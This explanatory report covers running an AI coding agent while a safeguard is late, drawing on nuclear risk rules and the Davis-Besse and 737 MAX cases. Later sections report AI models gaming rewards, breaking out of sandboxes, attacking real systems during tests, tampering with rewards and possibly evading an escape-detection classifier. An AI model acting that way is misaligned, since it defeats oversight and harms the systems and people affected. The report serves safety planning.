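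The plant's engineers start from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core. They use it to estimate how often core damage would occur with one item, such as a pump, set to "failed", and then with it set to "working". They subtract the second frequency from the first and multiply by the length of the outage to get the added probability of core damage. They do the same for a large early release, meaning a big escape of radioactivity before people nearby can get away.

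In an invented example, losing a pump raises the frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 4.65 in 100,000. This adds 1 in 10 million a day, so a ten-day outage adds a probability of one in a million, which is the guide's limit for a single outage under a permanent change to the rules. For a one-time extension, the NRC accepts up to ten times as much if the plant takes effective measures to offset the added risk. The notice of the guide's later revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), mentions no change to these limits.

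Some plants are allowed to recalculate the completion time themselves as conditions change. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving such programmes, sets out their limits.

| Rule | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability for one outage, permanent rule change | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Added probability for a one-time extension with offsetting measures | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
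| Added probability that sets a recalculated completion time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Added probability above which the plant must take extra measures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Total frequency above which a plant may not choose to operate this way | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

If only core damage is counted, the hypothetical pump could stay out of service for 100 days before the added probability reached the limit of 1 in 100,000. But no recalculated completion time may exceed 30 days. This cap limits the harm an error in the risk model can cause. The plant must also take extra measures once the added risk passes a tenth of the limit, which happens on day 10 for this pump. It must take them sooner if its engineers expect the risk to pass that level.

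Suppose a second item fails on day 12, and the added risk rises to one in a million a day. The engineers have to recalculate the limit within 12 hours, or within the item's ordinary completion time if that is shorter. They have used 1.2 of the 10 millionths of added risk they are allowed. The remaining 8.8 will last just under nine days, so the limit moves from day 30 to about day 21. If both pumps are out, the plant has lost the safety function and can't use a recalculated time.

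Nuclear plants must also periodically add up the risk from all their extensions, so that many small ones don't accumulate unnoticed. Together, the extensions must raise the yearly frequency of core damage by less than 1 in 100,000. An AI company with a dozen late mitigations could pass the check for each one and still not know its total risk.

The NRC treats the per-outage limits as approximate and expects them to be used with engineering judgement. It has also found that estimates of the risk added by an outage are less sensitive to uncertainty than estimates for a change in the plant's design, for example. This is because the reactor faces the same hazards as before but runs longer without one protection, and most errors in the risk model affect the estimates with and without that protection alike. This reasoning applies only partly to an AI system, because its users and the AI model itself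 can change within weeks.

### When two mitigations are missing at once

Suppose the coding agent also depends on a sandbox that keeps it out of most of a customer's folders. With the monitor and the sandbox both working, the rate of serious harm is 0.004 a month. Losing either one multiplies the rate by five, to 0.02, an increase of 0.016. Losing both multiplies it by five twice, to 0.1, an increase of 0.096. This is three times the 0.032 that comes from adding the two separate increases.

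The sum is too low because each 0.016 was calculated with the other mitigation still working. The extra 0.064 comes from dangerous commands that either mitigation would have stopped if only the other were missing. When several items are out of service at the same time, the NRC has plants treat them as a single "configuration" and calculate its risk directly. Longer outages make such overlaps more likely. The NRC notes that overlaps have a small effect on a plant's average risk, but the risk during an overlap can be large.

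The risk while a mitigation is missing can depend on why it is missing. Nuclear engineers calculate risk differently when a pump is out for planned maintenance than when it has broken, because whatever broke it may also have broken the other pump. Suppose each pump fails 1 time in 100, and 1 in 10 of those failures has a cause that disables both. The chance that the remaining pump fails is about 1 in 100 during planned maintenance, but about 1 in 10 after a breakdown. If the plant hasn't finished checking for a shared cause when the ordinary completion time runs out, NRC rules require it to account for a possible shared cause in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment.

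The same question applies to a late monitor. The sandbox is no weaker than before if the delay is due to an engineer being on leave. But if the monitor is late because nobody can reliably tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, and the same team wrote the sandbox's rules, they may have the same weakness. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single flag switched off both the blocking and the logging.

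### Where AI harm rates come from

Nuclear engineers have long operating records for their equipment. AI developers have much less data, and most have measured model capabilities rather than risk. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

An early attempt to connect safeguards to a harm rate came in May 2025. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, considered an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Their hypothetical developer hires people to get past the safeguards and records how long each takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a success (*D*), how long people are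 willing to keep trying (*f*(*t*)), and the chance of success for someone who puts in time *t* (*p*(*t*)). The yearly risk is then

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

or the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can make use of two a day. With no safeguards, that takes 30 days. If getting each answer past the safeguards costs another day and a half, it takes 120 days, and many people would give up first.

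Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk in a world without the assistant from the risk with it, to find how much risk the assistant adds. A developer with a late safeguard should use the same inputs but instead subtract the risk with the safeguard from the risk without it.

They also simulated the sudden loss of every safeguard to a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any request. In their example, the risk rose quickly but still took three months to cross the acceptable level, because misuse attempts take time. The developer in the example had promised to fix such problems within one month, before the risk would become unacceptable. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and leave harms that take only days as an open problem. The coding agent poses this problem because it can delete a database in a second.

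Some harms happen long after the help that made them possible. Someone who gets crucial help in August, while the safeguard is missing, may not cause any harm until December, after it has arrived. The developer should therefore count all the harm that the gap makes possible, whenever it happens. Counting only the harm that occurs during the gap would underestimate the risk.

Newer work by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, covers more of the path from a model to an injury or a loss. They divide an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They estimate these figures for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how far a model with a given benchmark score would raise each one. The experts give a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values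 at random from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals for the damage. To estimate the effect of a delay, a developer could run the simulation once with the delayed safeguard in place and once without it.

Few experts know both AI and a field such as cybercrime, so the SaferAI researchers also tried using language models as estimators. Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks and compares the models' estimates with people's. Murray and colleagues still describe quantitative modelling of AI risk as "in its infancy", and say there is very little data on actual harm to check it against.

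Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks the expected harm from misaligned models into factors, such as how likely a kind of misalignment is and how likely the company is to catch it in time, but it grades most of them in words like "low" and "somewhat low". Using words may be more honest than inventing precise numbers, but it makes the effect of a delay hard to calculate, because a word can't be multiplied by the length of the delay. The risk can be graded "low" whether a safeguard is a month late or a year late.

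### Updating the rates during the gap

By the end of September, the coding agent has run for four months with no serious incident, and someone suggests lowering the estimated incident rate. Four months without an incident is weak evidence for lowering it. At the assessors' rate of 0.02 a month, with growing use and no approvals, they would expect about 0.11 incidents in that time, so there was a 90% chance of seeing none. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be about a 1 in 3 chance of seeing none.

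Dangerous commands that did no serious harm are much more informative, because there are about ten a month. If the logs show 30 in July instead of the expected 12, the assessors learn that the risk may be higher than they estimated, even if no database was lost. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar approach for misuse, in which people keep attacking the safeguards after release so that the developer can monitor the risk continuously.

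When the assessors change an estimate, they have to use the new value to calculate the risk both with and without the mitigation. The NRC warns that a plant can appear to cancel out an increase in risk by using new, lower figures for the changed case and old ones for the comparison. Suppose new evidence shows that dangerous commands are five times rarer than the assessors thought. The unmonitored rate falls from 0.02 to 0.004 a month. If they compare that with the old monitored rate, also 0.004, the missing monitor seems to add no risk. But the monitored rate has also fallen, to 0.0008, so the true difference is 0.0032 a month.

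### What to do when the rates are guesses

The main objection to this approach is that the numbers are mostly made up. The assessors' figure of 0.02 depends on a guess that 1 dangerous command in 500 does serious harm. If the true number is between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 100, and the share of dangerous commands is between half and double the estimate, the rate could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2 a month. Four months without the monitor would then add between 0.009 and 0.86 expected incidents. A calculation can also draw attention away from dangers that nobody knows how to quantify, which is a particular problem with attackers because they adapt.

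This is a good objection to treating 0.086 as a measurement, but a less convincing reason to skip the calculation. The company will make a decision anyway, and "it should be fine for a few more weeks" also relies on a guess about the rate. Having a number doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. Engineers produced numerical estimates for the Davis-Besse reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX, and both stayed in service for a time.

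Often the assessors only need to know whether the rate is above some level. With use growing at 20% a month, June to September is equivalent to 5.4 months at June's level. Dividing the budget of 0.03 by 5.4 gives a break-even value of about 0.0056. If the monitor would prevent more than 0.0056 serious incidents a month, or about one every 15 years, then four months without it is too long. Two assessors who estimate 0.01 and 0.05 can still agree to act, because both estimates are above the break-even value.

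Some comparisons remain valid even when the estimated rates are badly wrong. If dangerous commands are ten times more common than the assessors thought, approvals still reduce the risk by the same proportion, so the company can introduce them while people still disagree about the rate. It can often rank its late mitigations despite this uncertainty too, as long as the estimates for all of them depend on the same uncertain number. The ranking is less reliable when it compares very different harms, such as deleted files and stolen passwords.

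Ranges help too, but people tend to misuse them by picking the middle value. If the assessors think that 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 are equally likely, the average is 0.074, nearly four times the middle value. At that average, the company would have used up its whole budget by the middle of June. But Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

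Sometimes an error in the guessed rates could change the conclusion. With the approvals in place, the four-month total is 0.042 against a budget of 0.03, but it would fall within the budget if the true rates were about 30% lower than the estimates. Nobody can estimate these rates that closely. The assessors could then look for the input that adds the most uncertainty, which here is the share of dangerous commands that do serious harm. They could narrow the estimate of that share within days by replaying the logged commands on test copies of typical customer systems and counting how many destroy something the customer could not restore.

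## Two cases of continued operation while the remedy was late: Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two American regulators have faced the same problem as the coding agent's assessors, with far more at stake. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio run past the date by which it had asked for a safety inspection. In 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying while Boeing repaired its flight software. Both agencies estimated the risk and relied on interim measures. The reactor ran the extra seven weeks without an accident, although it turned out to have a hole in its lid. A second 737 MAX crashed before the software was repaired, killing 157 people.

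### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

A six-inch-thick steel cap, called the vessel head, closes the top of the Davis-Besse reactor, and metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. If a crack runs far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor can blow the nozzle out and let cooling water escape through the hole. In 2001, cracked nozzles were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 of that year or show why they could safely wait.

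Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor, so Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated how the NRC handled the request. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had good reason to expect cracks and leaks at Davis-Besse, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse was probably leaking too.

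The plant's operating rules allowed no such leak. But the NRC decided that it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and it could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down. It drafted an order anyway, arguing that a hazardous condition might exist. In September the staff had judged that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying, and they later concluded that it probably failed that one too.

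At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. FirstEnergy replied the next day with three main offers. It would lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit to slow the cracking, assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle blew out, and shut down by February 16 instead of March 31. The NRC accepted within days.

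The risk estimate behind this decision had two parts. NRC staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying them gives 5.4 in 100,000 a year. For the extra seven weeks, the NRC's figure was about 5 in a million. (Scaling the yearly figure gives nearer 7 in a million.)

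The risk was already high by the NRC's own standards. The yearly increase roughly doubled the plant's existing risk of core damage, and was more than five times the increase at which the NRC would generally refuse to change a plant's licence. The seven-week figure was ten times what NRC guidance suggested for relaxing operating rules. It would fall within the later limit of 1 in 100,000 for a one-time extension, but only if the interim measures offset the risk.

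These measures probably offset little of the risk. One NRC official called them "window dressing", since running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The staff did expect the dedicated operator to make a real difference. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy had always planned to give the task to an operator who also had other duties.

### The hole in the vessel head

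The plant shut down on February 16, as agreed, for the outage in which it would inspect its nozzles (NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). On March 7 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Reactor water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through the cracked nozzles and eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way, the plant would have depended on its backup systems to prevent a meltdown.

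The estimate didn't cover the danger of corrosion. NRC staff had considered only cracks running around a nozzle. Cracks running lengthwise are less likely to blow a nozzle out, but they let water escape. The staff apparently thought the water would flash into steam and leave harmless deposits, and they blamed the deposits they knew about on leaking joints above the head. The three engineering professors GAO hired to check the estimate concluded that the NRC should have anticipated corrosion. French plants had already found it. In a 1994 memo, the NRC had also recognised the possibility, but ruled it out as a short-term problem because it expected the acid to need at least six to nine years to threaten the head. The danger therefore depended on how long Davis-Besse had already been leaking, which a calculation covering only the next seven weeks could not address.

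NRC inspectors at the plant had some of the missing evidence. They knew about acid deposits on the vessel head and in clogged air monitors, but they did not realise what the deposits could mean and did not fully pass the information on.

The professors also criticised the NRC for not calculating how uncertain its estimate was. They thought the margin of error would have been so wide that the estimate was of little certain value. The estimate's role in the decision is unclear, since some officials relied on it heavily and another ignored it. The agency kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written assessment. GAO could not tell from the records whether the decision had been reasonable.

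### The regulator's defence

NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and that the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. Some of the staff had worried about the delay, but none had told managers that the cracks were probably bad enough to blow out a nozzle. The agency had also projected that the cracks would barely grow in seven weeks. This part of the defence holds up fairly well, since no nozzle blew out, but it doesn't address the criticism that the staff had left out corrosion.

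The officials also said they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Such frequent use is weak evidence that the process works unless someone checks how those decisions turned out.

The sharpest dispute was over the NRC's motive. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had acted in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003), replying as chairman on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, described the postponement as a "slight delay", accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part, and called the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the records to settle whether cost had influenced the decision, which is a good reason to record the justification for a delay when the decision is made.

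The NRC (2004) also complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance, and rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. This triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when that angle is too steep. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

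The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7. According to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the directive warned of a possible crash and referred pilots to their existing procedures for a "runaway stabilizer", in which part of the tail moves without a command. The directive did not mention MCAS, which most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it believed an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

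Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive's long list of symptoms did not let pilots identify an MCAS failure, and that it should have required training. Canada was the only country to require extra training and new procedures for its airlines, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020).

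In December, FAA engineers estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unrepaired. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account. The engineers predicted that, with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life. They assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years, and that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake.

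### Why 15 predicted crashes did not ground the aircraft

The prediction covered 30 years without a repair, but the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019. The committee's staff spread the predicted crashes evenly over the 30 years and calculated one every two years. At that rate, about 0.3 crashes would be expected in the eight months from December 2018 to July 2019.

But the fleet was still small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Allowing for new deliveries, about 400 aircraft would have been flying on average until July, for a total of 267 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes is then about 0.03, or a chance of roughly 1 in 36. That chance could be twice as high if the fleet took decades to reach full size. The FAA probably saw the risk in roughly this way, as small and soon to end, but it was still a lot to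 accept for an airliner.

This rough calculation also depends heavily on how many pilots respond properly.

| Share of pilots who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes, December 2018 to July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 0.69 |

There were already reasons to doubt the figure of 1 in 100. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a false MCAS activation, long enough to lose a real aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

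The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The Lion Air crash was itself a warning, because the same arithmetic put the chance of a crash in the aircraft's first 17 months, when the fleet was even smaller, at less than 1 in 50. Pilots may have failed more often before the directive, but then the estimate depended on a short written notice having greatly improved their performance.

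FAA officials gave simpler reasons for letting the aircraft fly. The agency's administrator testified that the FAA had believed the directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that pilots are "part of the system" and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. He also said he was unfamiliar with the details of the risk estimate. The FAA has not told the committee which of its leaders knew about the estimate.

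### The repair that was six weeks away

On November 27, 2018, a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the MCAS repair would take "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have been early January. January passed without a repair. Boeing kept delivering aircraft, nearly 150 between the two crashes, which increased the fleet by more than half, to 387.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, fifteen weeks after the official's forecast. False sensor data had again triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

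Boeing had finished its last engineering test flight of the new software by late April, according to its *737 MAX Updates* (2019), so the FAA's original expectation of July may have been realistic for the narrow repair. But the work kept growing. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that investigators and regulators identified after the crashes, and describes a new software design that uses two flight computers at once. The aircraft was still grounded in September 2020, 22 months after the six-week forecast.

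### The alert that did not work

The 737 MAX was also missing a cockpit alert, "AOA Disagree", which was supposed to light up when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was standard equipment, but a 2015 software change accidentally made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which fewer than one in five of the delivered aircraft had. Boeing did not notice the error when it tested the change.

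Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the 737 MAX. Its experts decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and could wait for the next planned update of the display software (AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019)). Boeing expected that update in 2020. The House committee found that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had agreed to the delay.

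Boeing did not tell the FAA itself, or the airlines, that the alert was not working until after the Lion Air crash (Los Angeles Times, 2019). An FAA official said Boeing waited 13 months (Insurance Journal, 2019), though August 2017 to November 2018 is 15 months. In October 2017, a Boeing employee had argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. By the time of the crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert.

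Boeing maintained that the alert gave pilots only supplementary information and required no specific action from them. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the alert, but said Boeing still had to make it work because it was part of the approved design.

Even if the original decision was reasonable, the alert mattered more after the Lion Air crash, because the FAA was now relying on pilots to recognise a sensor failure. Its directive listed AOA Disagree among the signs, "if the option is installed". Most aircraft did not have the option, so the missing alert weakened the interim measure for the other fault. Boeing then brought the repair forward. It also convened a safety board, which again concluded that the alert was unnecessary for safe operation. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft did not have a working alert either.

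### Where the reassessments broke down

Both agencies counted on people to act quickly in an emergency, without good evidence that they would. The NRC could have learned from the staffing plan that FirstEnergy's operator had other duties. The FAA could have tested ordinary airline crews in a simulator without warning them what was coming. A test of 30 crews has a 96% chance of producing at least one failure if 1 crew in 10 would fail, but only a 26% chance if 1 in 100 would. Such a test would have been practical, since within about a month of the second crash Boeing had put pilots and managers from two-thirds of the airlines flying the 737 MAX through simulator sessions with its new software.

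The coding agent's company makes a similar assumption when it expects human approvals to halve the rate of serious harm. It could test this by slipping harmless but dangerous-looking commands into the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

The NRC and the FAA made different mistakes about time. FirstEnergy shut down Davis-Besse on the agreed date, so the NRC was right about when the delay would end. But it calculated the risk as if the danger began on December 31, although the corrosion had been under way for years. For the 737 MAX, Boeing expected the delay to end in January, and the FAA expected it to end in July. A rule that made the FAA decide again only when its own date passed would have forced a new decision four months after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. A rule linked to Boeing's forecast would have forced one two months before the crash. A limit on the number of aircraft,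 like the limit of 500 customers in the coding agent's mitigation record, might have done the same.

If the FAA had decided again in January, it might have made the same decision. But it would have done so knowing that the first forecast was wrong and the fleet was growing, and someone might have asked again about the 1 in 100 figure.

The NRC's deadline succeeded in forcing a decision, and the threat of an order persuaded FirstEnergy to give up six weeks of operation. But the agency had no specific guidance on how to make that decision, or on whether to reopen it when one of the promised measures turned out to be much weaker than the staff had thought. There were even fewer safeguards on Boeing's deferral of the cockpit alert. Boeing had set a date three years away, and it kept delivering aircraft with the same fault until the Lion Air crash.

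### What hindsight may exaggerate

People study these two cases because they went badly. Regulators often let a plant or an aircraft operate with a known problem, and most of those decisions never lead to an inquiry. The two cases can therefore show how a reassessment goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The seven-week delay at Davis-Besse was probably less serious than the cavity makes it look. The corrosion had been developing for years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same hole. The delay mainly exposed people to the risk from that hole for another seven weeks. The complaint that the NRC exceeded its own risk guidelines doesn't depend on hindsight, because the agency had both the risk estimate and the guidelines in 2001.

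The second 737 MAX crash does not prove that the FAA's estimate was wrong, since an event with a chance of 1 in 36 does sometimes happen. Two crashes in such a small fleet are much harder to attribute to luck, but the FAA had seen only one when it decided. The committee's report is also partisan. The committee's senior Republicans, in a statement carried by AJOT, stressed that the FAA had followed its certification process and relied on assumptions that "we now know" it must re-evaluate. That is a fair defence of officials who had never heard of Boeing's simulator test, but a weaker defence of the 1 in 100 figure, which the FAA could have questioned after the first crash.

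Nobody can know whether a working AOA Disagree alert would have saved either flight. Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the Lion Air crew less aware of what was happening. They also thought a working alert could have warned the crew of an earlier flight, and then the mechanics, about the faulty sensor before flight 610 took off.

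## Choosing interim measures and checking that they work

On July 1, the coding agent's company knows that the monitor is late and that its risk budget will run out in about three weeks if nothing changes. It needs an interim measure it can put in place within days. Several of the measures that are easiest to switch on would do almost nothing about deleted files and stolen passwords.

### What each measure does and costs

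The company could limit the agent to vetted customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes checking people's identity and intended use, making it hard for one person to open many accounts, and requiring customers to have good security so that attackers can't get in through a trusted account. Vetting takes staff time and requires personal data that some legitimate customers won't want to hand over. Limiting access is also harder after release, because the company has to take the agent away from people who already use it.

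The company could limit what the agent can do by removing tools, cutting its network connection, restricting which folders it can open, or capping how long it works without a person. These limits still apply when nobody notices that the agent is misbehaving, so they are attractive when the missing mitigation is a monitor. But an agent that can't download software packages can't build many ordinary programs. Removing a tool can also backfire. Anthropic warns that agents in security tests often look for another way when they can't complete a task, so the company should stop giving the agent jobs that need the missing tool.

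Rate limits cap how many requests or commands each account can send in an hour. They reduce the total exposure and slow down anyone who needs many attempts to get past a safeguard. They inconvenience the heaviest users, who may be the company's best customers, and an attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

Making a filter stricter means lowering the score at which it blocks a request. Suppose the agent gets 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious. At the normal setting, the malware filter stops 95 of those and wrongly refuses 1 harmless request in 1,000, or about 100 a day. At a stricter setting, it stops 99 but wrongly refuses 1 harmless request in 50, or about 2,000 a day. The stricter setting adds about 475 false refusals for each extra malicious request it stops. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. That many false refusals may be worth accepting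 to block help with biological weapons, but not to block crude malware.

If there is no filter to tighten, the quickest one to build is a general language model instructed to judge each request. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this takes little work to set up, while training a dedicated classifier takes longer. However, using a general model this way adds computing cost and delay to every request, and people can get past it by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps.

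People are better than filters at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now, but they are slow, and some users won't want strangers reading their work. The agent ran a million commands in June. At 20 seconds per command, the company would need about 35 full-time reviewers to approve them all, while approving only the riskiest 1% would take about 56 hours a month. Asking customers to approve their own agents' commands would cost the company very little, but people who approve commands all day tend to stop reading them.

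Finally, the company could return to an earlier model. This is most useful when an upgrade caused the problem, because it restores the system that the assessors examined. However, customers lose the improvements, and any flaws that the upgrade fixed come back. Probes and other safeguards that engineers tuned to the new model may not work on the old one. Anthropic did something similar during training in February 2026, when it saw its Mythos Preview model learning to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments before resuming. A company can do this only if it has kept the old version and, for a product in service, that version's safeguards.

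### Matching the measure to the harm

To choose among these, the company can write out the steps that lead to the harm and find the step where the missing mitigation would have intervened. For the late monitor, the steps are that a customer gives the agent a task, the agent chooses a dangerous command, the command runs, and the customer loses something they can't restore. The monitor would have stopped the command just before it ran. An interim measure has to stop the same commands or limit the damage afterwards.

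The malware filter interrupts a different sequence of events, which starts with a customer who wants to do harm. The table compares what each measure would do if the filter also failed.

| Measure | Action monitor missing | Malware filter missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | Weak, because honest customers' agents delete files too | Strong, if the vetting is good |
| Fewer tools, no internet | Strong against whatever the removed tool could do | Weak, because the agent can still write the malware |
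| Rate limits | Fewer commands, but one is enough to wipe a database | Slows people who need many attempts |
| Stricter filter on requests | Weak, because the request is usually harmless | Does nothing until the company has a working filter to tighten |
| A person approves risky commands | Strong, if reviewers pay attention | Weak, because malicious customers would approve their own commands |
| Earlier model | Helps if that model chose fewer dangerous commands | Helps if that model was worse at writing malware |

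Some good interim measures aren't on the usual list. For example, the agent could copy each file before changing or deleting it, so that customers can undo the damage. Copies wouldn't protect against stolen passwords, so the company would also need another measure, such as blocking access to the folders where passwords are stored.

Nuclear plants offer examples of both good and bad matches. When fire protection equipment is out of order, a plant often posts a fire watch, a person who looks for fires and fire hazards. The NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)* (2015) explains that an hourly patrol is usually enough if the area still has working automatic detectors. If it doesn't, the watch generally has to be continuous, because it is then the only way to detect a fire.

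In 1996 NRC inspectors found a plant using hourly patrols to make up for design faults that could have kept operators from shutting the reactor down safely after a fire. A patrol might have spotted a fire sooner, but it would not have helped the operators with the shutdown. The plant also hadn't told them about the faults or given them temporary instructions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reviewed more logs to make up for a missing control that blocks harmful actions.

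Another mistake is to count an existing practice as an interim measure. In 2010 the nuclear industry proposed that operators' routine rounds, made once per shift, could compensate for missing protection against certain electrical faults. The NRC replied that the rounds were not enough by themselves, although at one plant it accepted them together with extra checks on the fire detectors. If the coding agent's company already samples its logs every week, the assessors have presumably included that in their estimate of the risk without the monitor, so calling it an interim measure would not lower the risk.

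### Anthropic's freeze and pauses in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month as an interim measure because its review process had fallen behind. Automated checks were flagging problems faster than people could deal with them. According to Anthropic's account of August 31, the company had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used a model's written reasoning as training material. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

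A freeze on changes keeps the backlog from growing, but it still allows training in flawed environments already in use. Anthropic handled those separately by asking the staff responsible for each environment to test and repair it. It reinstated the flagged environments, more than 10% of those in use, only after repairs, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before another training run.

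Human review was the weak point. Reviewers dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

An experiment gives some idea of how useful the review was. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several publicly available Claude models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that training on unreviewed environments can do serious damage. It doesn't show how much damage the spring backlog did, because all 80 environments were flawed, and most of those in ordinary use presumably were not.

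After the July incidents, in which models under test broke into real systems, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. This matched the harm well, since the break-ins had happened during such evaluations. While the evaluations were paused, the company built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by the end of August.

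Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A model in training might learn to evade the new classifier, so Anthropic built a modified version for these environments. Most of the training had resumed by August 31. Some high-risk environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic deployed an updated classifier, which it planned to do "soon".

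Cutting off the internet isn't always possible, even in a test. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, its testers had deliberately given the model internet access. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs such access, Anthropic now plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted actions. It also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the models had been told that they did not have access. This was false, and it may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

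These pauses were easier to impose than a restriction on a product, because the burden fell mainly on Anthropic and its testing partners. But they carried some risk, since a company that pauses evaluations learns less about the model it is developing. This matters if the release date stays the same.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

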